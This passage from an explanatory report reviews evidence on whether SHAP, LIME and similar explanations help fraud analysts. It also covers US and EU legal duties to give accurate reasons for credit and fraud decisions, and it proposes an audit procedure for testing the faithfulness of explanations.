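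Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with the same analysts but different conditions:

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Frauds caught, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Average time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 s |
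| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| With random features | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62 s |

In 2021 the score seemed to make the analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy. In 2022 the score improved accuracy and explanations did not improve it further, but SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower.

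The earlier evidence that explanations help was weaker than it looked. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the 2021 gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it wasn't. Even the drop in accuracy after analysts saw the score was significant only at the lenient 10% level, and each group compared had just 200 payments.

The fraud rate also affected which condition was most accurate. In 2021 the researchers chose payments so that about half were fraudulent, whereas in 2022 they kept the real rate of 15%. If the analysts had caught frauds and rejected honest orders at their 2021 rates when only 15% of payments were fraudulent, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. Data alone would have lost first place to explanations.

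The score would still have looked harmful, so this arithmetic explains only part of the reversal. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may also have judged differently in 2021 because they weren't used to seeing so much fraud. Chance could account for some of the change too.

Accuracy, like the fidelity of surrogate rules, is misleading when fraud is uncommon. An analyst who approved every payment in 2022 would have been right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than any in the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the order's value. A wrongly rejected order cost 0.8 times its value on average, because the customer might pay another way.

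By this measure, LIME did worst despite having the highest accuracy. But none of the differences in revenue lost were statistically significant, and other reasonable cost assumptions didn't change that.

The reported times also depend on the assumption that each case an analyst escalated to a senior colleague added ten minutes. Under that assumption, fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved.

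### Explanations made of random features

The 2022 experiment included two kinds of fake explanation. One listed random features from the model's data, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the IP address. The losses with these fakes were 9.0% and 9.7%, no higher than with the real explainers, which suggests that the content of the real explanations didn't help the analysts make better decisions.

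The analysts noticed that something was wrong. They rated the information's quality lower than when they had only the payment data, even though that data and the score were still on the screen. Their confidence fell to about the level they had reported with the score alone. But they did not escalate more cases than before.

The analysts caught 30% of frauds when fake explanations showed them irrelevant features, compared with 49% when they saw only the score. This doesn't fit the conclusion that fake explanations made no difference. Each group contained about 75 frauds, so the analysts caught roughly 15 fewer, which is hard to attribute to chance. But they saw the fake explanations last, after they had begun to approve more payments, so the order may explain the drop.

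The low ratings show that analysts can recognise an implausible explanation, but not that they can recognise an unfaithful one. They knew that the seconds in a timestamp are a silly reason to suspect fraud, but they could not tell whether the model used them. If it had, a faithful explanation would have looked just as silly. The experiment did not include a convincing but false explanation like the one for the thief's sofa order.

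Analysts' ratings of real explainers weren't consistent either. In 2021 they rated LIME significantly below SHAP and TreeInterpreter for helping them decide faster. In 2022 the same three people were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 27% with SHAP. The researchers had changed the questions, and ratings generally rose as the 2022 experiment went on, but LIME was no more faithful than before.

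Jesus and colleagues also found that LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of the features they listed. Analysts therefore saw largely different reasons for the same score depending on the explainer, but their accuracy did not differ significantly.

The experiment had only three analysts, the merchant's whole team, which is too few to represent the profession. Having 500 payments per group measures these analysts' decisions more precisely, but it doesn't show how others would respond. In interviews, one analyst said they stopped using explanations that didn't make sense, while another said they read and double-checked them. Three different people could easily have produced a different average. The analysts also got no feedback on their mistakes, so they had little chance to learn when to trust an explanation.

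### Eight versions of SHAP

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues published a larger test, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, in April 2026. Most of them work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company whose staff also took part in the two merchant studies.

In the study, 37 people completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, which covered maternal health, German loans, home-equity credit, income and real card payments. The payments came from a live fraud system, and about 9% were fraudulent. Participants reviewed them in an isolated copy of that system's review tool. Only five of the 37 were professional fraud analysts, although 25 had used Shapley explanations before.

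Participants saw the model's score, the case's data and a chart of the four features with the largest attributions. Short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high" repeated the main reasons. Participants then decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The conditions with explanations used the same layout and differed only in the version of SHAP. A control condition had no explanation.

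The versions differed in what they substituted for absent features:

| Absent features replaced by | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Top feature correct | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | **0.11** | 0.88 | 90% | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Averages | 0.19 | 0.83 | 83% | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Random values within fixed limits | 0.15 | 0.76 | 86% | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
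| Values from real cases (marginal) | 0.16 | 0.75 | 80% | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Real values, drawn separately for each feature | 0.16 | 0.75 | 82% | **1.52** | 1.20 | **1.19** |
| Values that fit the available features (conditional) | 0.16 | 0.77 | 63% | 1.23 | **1.58** | 0.99 |
| Values from a counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.77 | 53% | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Real cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.18 | **0.95** | 90% | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

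The last three columns are odds ratios. The confidence and accuracy ratios compare each version with showing no explanation, and the clarity ratios compare it with the average explanation. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If half the reviews would reach a given level of confidence without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 means that about 61% would reach it with one.

No version significantly improved accuracy, but the audit's estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit or moderate harm. For the version that used zeros, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.5. If people were right 75% of the time without an explanation, an odds ratio in that range would make them right 68% to 82% of the time with one.

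Participants did not prefer the versions of SHAP that did best on faithfulness tests. Replacing absent values with zeros gave the best deletion result, and using real cases with scores in a chosen range gave the best insertion result, but participants rated both as confusing. They found the version that drew each absent value separately clearest, but it did no better than average on either test and readily creates off-distribution inputs.

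Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also checked whether these and other measures predicted participants' ratings of individual explanations, controlling for case difficulty and participants' experience. None of the measures was associated with higher clarity or confidence. Participants were less confident when an explanation concentrated on a few features, although designers often assume that short explanations are easier to use.

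This analysis covered ratings, not whether decisions were correct. The only evidence about decisions is that eight explanations with different faithfulness results led to similar accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that developers can use such measures to debug explanations but shouldn't treat them as evidence of usefulness. By the same reasoning, high clarity ratings aren't evidence of faithfulness.

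### Confident readers, wrong top features

The "top feature correct" column contains an unplanned test of false explanations. Calculating SHAP values during a review would have been too slow, so Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to predict them. They compared the predictions with values from a much more thorough KernelSHAP calculation for the same version.

For the counterfactual version, the network put the wrong feature first 47% of the time, by that version's own definition. The conditional version was wrong 37% of the time. Yet these two versions raised confidence the most, and their clarity ratings were slightly above average. People rated the two versions whose networks were right 90% of the time as confusing.

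Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe the networks as accurate and attribute the differences in ratings to how the versions were defined. That is hard to accept for the counterfactual and conditional versions. People clearly felt confident despite frequent errors, but the figures don't prove that the errors made them more confident. The versions also differed in other ways, and some errors may have involved two features with nearly equal values.

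### Is this automation bias?

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a paper on explanations by language models, defines *automation bias* as people's tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of this bias because explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy.

The audit doesn't report whether people accepted the model's mistakes more often when they saw an explanation, which would be more direct evidence. It does show that for each step on its scale of model error, which measures how far the score was from the truth, the odds of a correct decision fell by 81%, but the odds of higher confidence fell by only 20%. People who were misled by the score often didn't realise it. However, some cases may have been difficult for both the model and the people. The result also combines reviews with and without explanations,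 so it doesn't show that explanations made the problem worse.

The increase in confidence also varied by type of explanation. All eight estimates were above 1, but the largest were for averages, conditional values and counterfactuals. For marginal SHAP, a common default, the estimate was 1.11, which is compatible with no effect. In the 2022 merchant study, analysts reported more confidence with explanations but didn't escalate significantly fewer cases. These studies therefore provide stronger evidence of overconfidence than of a change in how much people rely on the model.

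The audit also had no random explanations, so it can't separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of seeing any explanation. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for written explanations of electricity forecasts. Explanations written for a different case raised confidence about as much as the right ones. But the readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and people may react differently.

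### When readers can and can't tell

A faithful explanation can matter more when people have little other information. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve had a highlighted stretch that supposedly determined its class. The highlight covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch, depending on the group, but otherwise looked the same. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 new curves.

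Participants were right 69% of the time with fully correct highlights, 62.5% at 85% correctness, 54% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%. The difference between the top two groups was inconclusive, but the bottom two groups did clearly worse. Correct explanations therefore helped, but only for some participants. Of the 51 who saw fully correct highlights, 14 could name the pattern that separated the classes.

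Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the highlights were fully correct. If a company asked its users whether an explanation had helped them understand the model, their answers would therefore be least informative when the explanation was wrong. These participants weren't analysts, and the curves were artificial. A fraud analyst can compare an explanation with the rest of the payment details, which makes a nonsensical one easier to spot but also lets the analyst judge the case without it.

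People in other settings do react to obviously nonsensical explanations. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared random explanations with ones that closely matched the model. When a classifier was right 76% of the time, users trusted it most with the closely matched explanations and mistrusted it most with the random ones. They didn't trust a classifier that was right only 3% of the time, whatever explanation they saw.

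False explanations are harder to detect when they look sensible. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed that misleading explanations could persuade domain experts to trust a problematic model.

Preference studies usually don't test whether analysts can spot a false explanation. In the user study for *PARs*, 24 of 30 regular users of anomaly detection systems preferred explanations written as rules, but the researchers had told them to assume that every explanation was accurate. Their answers may help a designer choose a format, but they aren't evidence that the rules accurately describe a detector.

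None of these experiments gave professional fraud analysts a true explanation and a convincing false one for the same alert. To do this with the thief's sofa order, researchers would tell some analysts about the missing date of birth and others about the freight forwarder's warehouse, then compare the two groups' decisions and ratings.

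## What should an auditor test before relying on an explanation?

People often can't tell a false explanation from a true one, so someone has to test explanations before anyone relies on them. The law requires an accurate explanation only in some cases, depending mainly on what the business does to the customer.

### What the rules require

US lenders have the strictest duty. When they refuse credit, Regulation B requires them to give the applicant the principal reasons. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system actually scored. It must name every factor that was a principal reason, even one such as the age of a car, which the applicant may not see as relevant to credit. It need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB thinks more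 than four reasons are unlikely to help.

A SHAP list may cover only part of a decision that combines a score with an employee's review. If an application's score falls in a grey band and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. If the application passes the scoring stage but an employee refuses it, the reasons must come from the review alone.

Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, a lender doesn't have to give notice when it refuses a card at the point of sale because the circumstances suggest fraud, such as heavy use in a short time. But the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) generally counts closing one customer's credit account as an adverse action, which requires reasons, unless the account is inactive or in default. A bank may therefore have to explain a fraud score accurately when it uses the score to close an account,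 but not when it uses it to decline a payment.

Two recent changes left this duty in place. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on these notices that were withdrawn in May 2025, including one on complex algorithms. In April 2026 the bureau published a rule that ended liability under Regulation B for lending practices that are discriminatory only in their effects. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Shanklin and colleagues note that neither change affected the official interpretation on accurate reasons.

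US guidance on how banks manage their models doesn't require an accurate reason for each alert. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) on 17 April to replace the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. It mentions "interpretability measures" only as one possible way to check a model's design. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that writes explanations of money-laundering alerts. The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the OCC, which regulates US national banks.

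In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can require an explanation of an individual decision that is fully automated and has legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 then entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria about a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be, and that is close to a counterfactual explanation.

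Whether the GDPR requires this for a fraud alert depends on the consequences. A frozen bank account is more likely to count as a significant effect than one declined purchase. A decision that an analyst really makes isn't fully automated, but the Court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems played in a decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes scoring people's creditworthiness, but that entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The right therefore covers a credit-scoring model but normally not a card-fraud detector, even if both use the same SHAP software. A fraud detector could still be high-risk under another entry, for example if it decides who receives public benefits. The Act originally set August 2026 as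 the start date for most of the high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for uses such as credit scoring, to December 2027 at the latest.

Financial supervisors have also considered explanation methods. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) wrote *Managing explanations* for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, though the views are their own. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, notes that SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals are unstable and may be inaccurate, and that there is no reference truth to check them against. According to a summary reposted by the website NoCash, the institute's paper accepts that banks may need to use less explainable models if these perform better, with adequate safeguards, and also suggests that regulators could restrict complex models used to calculate banks' required capital.

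The lack of a reference truth is a real problem, but auditors can partly solve it with known-answer tests.

### Eight checks, in order

None of these rules prescribes a test procedure, but research on faithfulness and manipulation supports the following checks. They work best in this order because later checks depend on choices made in earlier ones.

1. Write down what the explanation claims. "The alert depended on these three features" and "these three features were enough to raise it" need different tests. A written claim stops the model's owner from switching to whichever measure gives the best result, but the claim may still be false.

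2. Fix and log the model version, threshold, explainer, random seed and reference data, then run the explainer again. If the list changes, somebody has left a setting out of the log. Changing only the seed then shows how much the list depends on chance. An explainer that makes the same mistake every time will pass.

3. Plant a known cause in a copy of the model. For example, the copy could add 300 points to any payment whose merchant number ends in 7. The auditor then explains payments that only the copy flags, and the lists should name the merchant number. This catches faults such as mislabelled columns or an explainer connected to an old model. It is an easy test for SHAP, though, because SHAP credits a separately added term to its own feature. In a harder version, the auditor labels all such payments as fraud in the training data and retrains the copy, so that the model learns the pattern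 itself. Even then, the explainer may miss more complicated causes.

4. Randomise the model, as in the sanity checks on neural networks, and explain the same alerts. With decision trees, the auditor can retrain on shuffled labels instead. Lists that hardly change fail the test, but lists that do change may still be wrong.

5. Change the named features within realistic limits and score the case again. The new values should come from similar real payments and must make sense together. If the alert remains, it didn't depend on the list alone, although the list may still contain a sufficient cause, as with the foreign IP address and phone number. This test also misses omissions, so the auditor should change the unlisted features one at a time as well.

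6. Repeat the change test with randomly chosen features. If these clear alerts nearly as often as the listed ones, the test is too easy, perhaps because most scores are barely above the threshold. Random picks from hundreds of features will mostly be irrelevant, so a stricter comparison uses features whose values are also unusual in that case. Beating random lists shows that the explanations contain some information, but they may still be incomplete.

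7. Replay recorded decisions. The auditor resubmits the stored inputs and compares both the score and the list with what the analyst saw at the time. This can expose a model substituted for the audit. It can also reveal that the analyst's screen used a faster, less accurate approximation, like the networks that often put the wrong feature first in the test of eight SHAP versions. It doesn't replace the consistency test for models that misbehave only on artificial cases.

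8. Repeat the checks after every retraining and after any change to the threshold or reference data. This catches explanations that were faithful only to the old model. Customers and fraudsters can also change their behaviour between retrainings, so the auditor needs to test fresh alerts from time to time.

### An audit of 40,000 alerts

Suppose a bank's fraud model uses 200 features and raised 40,000 alerts last year. For each alert, the analyst saw three features selected by SHAP. The bank states in writing that the payment would not have raised an alert if these three features had been at ordinary values.

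The auditor draws 300 of the alerts at random. For each one, the auditor finds 20 similar real payments that raised no alert. The auditor then tests the flagged payment 20 times, each time replacing its values for the three features with those from a different one of the 20 payments. The list passes only if the alert clears all 20 times.

All 300 lists pass. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the p that solves

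> (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 0.99%. In other words, if 1% of the year's lists were false by this test, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. A quick approximation for samples with no failures is 3 divided by the sample size.

A failure rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 400 false lists among the 40,000. If one of the 300 lists had failed, the upper bound would have been about 1.6%. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the auditor would have to test about 3,000 alerts without finding a failure.

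An auditor can also learn little about small groups from this bound. If only 12 of the 300 alerts involved business accounts, finding no failures among them shows only that the failure rate for business accounts is below 22%. An auditor who is worried about those accounts needs a separate sample of them. The calculation is valid only if the auditor, not the bank, chose the alerts at random, and it applies only to last year's alerts.

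The auditor then repeats the test with three randomly chosen unusual features instead of the listed ones. This clears 57 of the 300 alerts (19%), so the listed features do much better than chance.

Finally, the auditor changes the unlisted features one at a time. In 24 of the 300 alerts (8%), changing one unlisted feature is enough to clear the alert. The bank's claim is still true for these alerts, since changing the listed features also clears them, but the lists leave out a feature the alerts depended on. This may not matter much to a fraud analyst. But if the bank selected its reasons for credit refusals in the same way and got the same result, the auditor would have to ask whether 8% of the refusal notices left out a principal reason.

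### What different levels of access allow

An auditor who can only submit cases and read scores can run most of this audit. The change test on the listed features takes 6,000 scores, the random comparison takes another 6,000, and changing each of the other 197 features once takes about 59,000.

Recomputing the explanations takes far more model scores than testing them. With KernelSHAP's default number of samples and a background of 100 payments, explaining one alert takes about 245,000 scores, and explaining all 300 takes 73 million. A limit on queries could therefore prevent the auditor from checking how the bank produced its lists but still let the auditor test whether they are true.

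The auditor can also plant a cause by adding points to the scores before they reach the explainer. However, scores alone can't prove that the model ignores a feature, because the feature may matter only in a combination that nobody tested.

With the full model, the auditor can sometimes tell whether a field affects the score. A field can't affect it if no tree splits on that field and no earlier step uses it to calculate another one. The auditor can also randomise the model and run TreeSHAP, which needs access to the trees. But Kumar and Kasyap's tests showed that full access doesn't make the explanations complete.

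An auditor who has the training data can build realistic replacements, choose a background independently of the bank, and run the harder version of the planting test.

Even full access to the model and its data doesn't prove that this model makes the real decisions, so the auditor also needs decision records that the owner couldn't have altered.

A bank that buys its model may have no more access than an outside auditor. The Federal Reserve accepts that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but still considers it sound practice for banks to validate the models they buy. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* reports that *Managing explanations* keeps the same expectations for third-party tools. It cites a 2024 survey by UK regulators in which half of the firms only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties.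 Banks that buy their models could at least run the change test and secure the right to do so in the contract.

### The evidence behind compliance claims

Three papers from 2026 present SHAP as suitable for compliance in fraud detection, but little of their evidence is about whether the reasons SHAP lists for a particular alert are the model's real reasons.

Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, tested several models on 590,540 online transactions. They say that SHAP explanations of one model, a tree-based XGBoost, are suitable for documentation under SR 11-7, which supervisors have since replaced. For their main evidence, they drew 30 samples of 200 transactions, ranked the features by importance in each sample and found that the rankings agreed closely (Kendall's W = 0.9912). This shows that the same features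 matter most in different samples, but the list of features for any single alert could still be wrong.

A graph neural network received the same assessment, and the rankings in its explanations agreed perfectly. Those explanations rank 64 internal values of the network instead of fields such as the amount or country, so an analyst couldn't use them to find out what was suspicious about a payment.

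Uddin and Aziz also measured faithfulness, with less convincing results. When they kept only the top five features, XGBoost scored 0.5000 on what they describe as the AUC that remains. An AUC of 0.5 means that a model tells fraud from honest payments no better than chance. They call a similar result of 0.4949 for a neural network "near-chance", but don't say the same of XGBoost. It's also unclear what they measured, because one of the other results is negative and an AUC can't be negative.

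Removing the top five features lowered XGBoost's AUC by 0.19, which is better evidence that the model depended on the listed features. But this is also a result for the whole dataset. Uddin and Aziz warn that users must validate SHAP separately for each type of model and suggest that interpretable models may be safer for compliance.

*Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) recommends SHAP for a European bank's fraud detector because it offers "compliance-grade auditability". This recommendation is based on ratings drawn from earlier literature, not on a test of the bank's explanations. SHAP gets 3 out of 5 for auditability and 4 for traceability, which combine to a compliance score of 3.40, or "medium" on the paper's scale.

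Mestre and colleagues then multiply the score by 1.15 because the system blocks payments automatically and so needs more accountability. The result is 3.91, which counts as "high". A stricter requirement should make an explanation harder to approve, but here it raises the grade. The paper also cites Article 22(3) of the GDPR as a source of the right to meaningful information, but that article covers safeguards such as human intervention and the right to contest a decision. The right to information about the logic comes from other articles, including Article 15.

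In *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, Gul and Homayounvala (2026) describe TreeSHAP's breakdown of a prediction as exactly the kind of evidence an auditor needs. They add random noise to SHAP values to protect privacy, then measure faithfulness by how closely the noisy values match the originals, so the original explanations score 100% by definition. This measures how much the noise changed the explanations, but the originals could all have been wrong about the model's reasons.

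Their experiment is more useful as a warning about sharing explanations. Using only SHAP values, an attacker could tell whether a transaction had been in the training data 61.67% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They had deliberately made the model prone to memorising its data, so the risk may be lower for other models. Still, a bank that gives outside auditors thousands of SHAP lists may reveal something about its customers. A change test run inside the bank can produce just a count of failures.

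### Detectors that are interpretable from the start

An interpretable detector avoids many of these problems. A scorecard assigns points for each factor and adds them up. *Explainable boosting machines*, which Uddin and Aziz mention as an alternative to SHAP, are more flexible. They learn a separate curve for each feature, and sometimes a surface for a pair of features, then add the results. These added terms are the model's actual calculation, so, as with a rule-based detector, there is no separate explainer that could be wrong about it. The auditor still has to replay recorded decisions, because the bank could be using a different model from the one it disclosed.

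Even with a simple scorecard, the principal reasons can depend on how the lender chooses them. The CFPB accepts two methods. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

Suppose a refused applicant gets 20 points for payment history and 10 for length of credit history. Applicants who barely passed average 35 and 22, so the larger shortfall is in payment history, by 15 points to 12. All applicants average 38 and 30, so the larger shortfall is in length of credit history, by 20 points to 18. Both rankings are accurate, and the lender may use either, but an applicant who receives only the top reason will get different advice depending on which one the lender uses. The auditor therefore needs a written claim that states which group the applicant was compared with.

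Simple models can also catch less fraud or raise more false alarms. In Uddin and Aziz's tests, logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, caught 35.5% of frauds, and 27.3% of its alerts were correct. XGBoost caught 39.5%, and 60.9% of its alerts were correct. For every fraud caught, logistic regression raised about 2.7 false alerts and XGBoost about 0.6. This comparison probably overstates how much performance is lost by using an interpretable model, because logistic regression is one of the simplest options. Uddin and Aziz didn't test explainable boosting machines, so their results don't show how much of the gap a better interpretable model would close.

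A complex model with tested explanations is easier to justify for stopping card payments, where false alerts are expensive and the bank may not owe the customer a reason. It is harder to justify for refusing credit, because the lender must be able to give accurate reasons for each decision. A bank could use a complex model for payments and an interpretable one for credit, but it would have to keep the two decisions separate. If an alert from the complex model contributes to a refusal of credit, the bank may have to explain that alert too.
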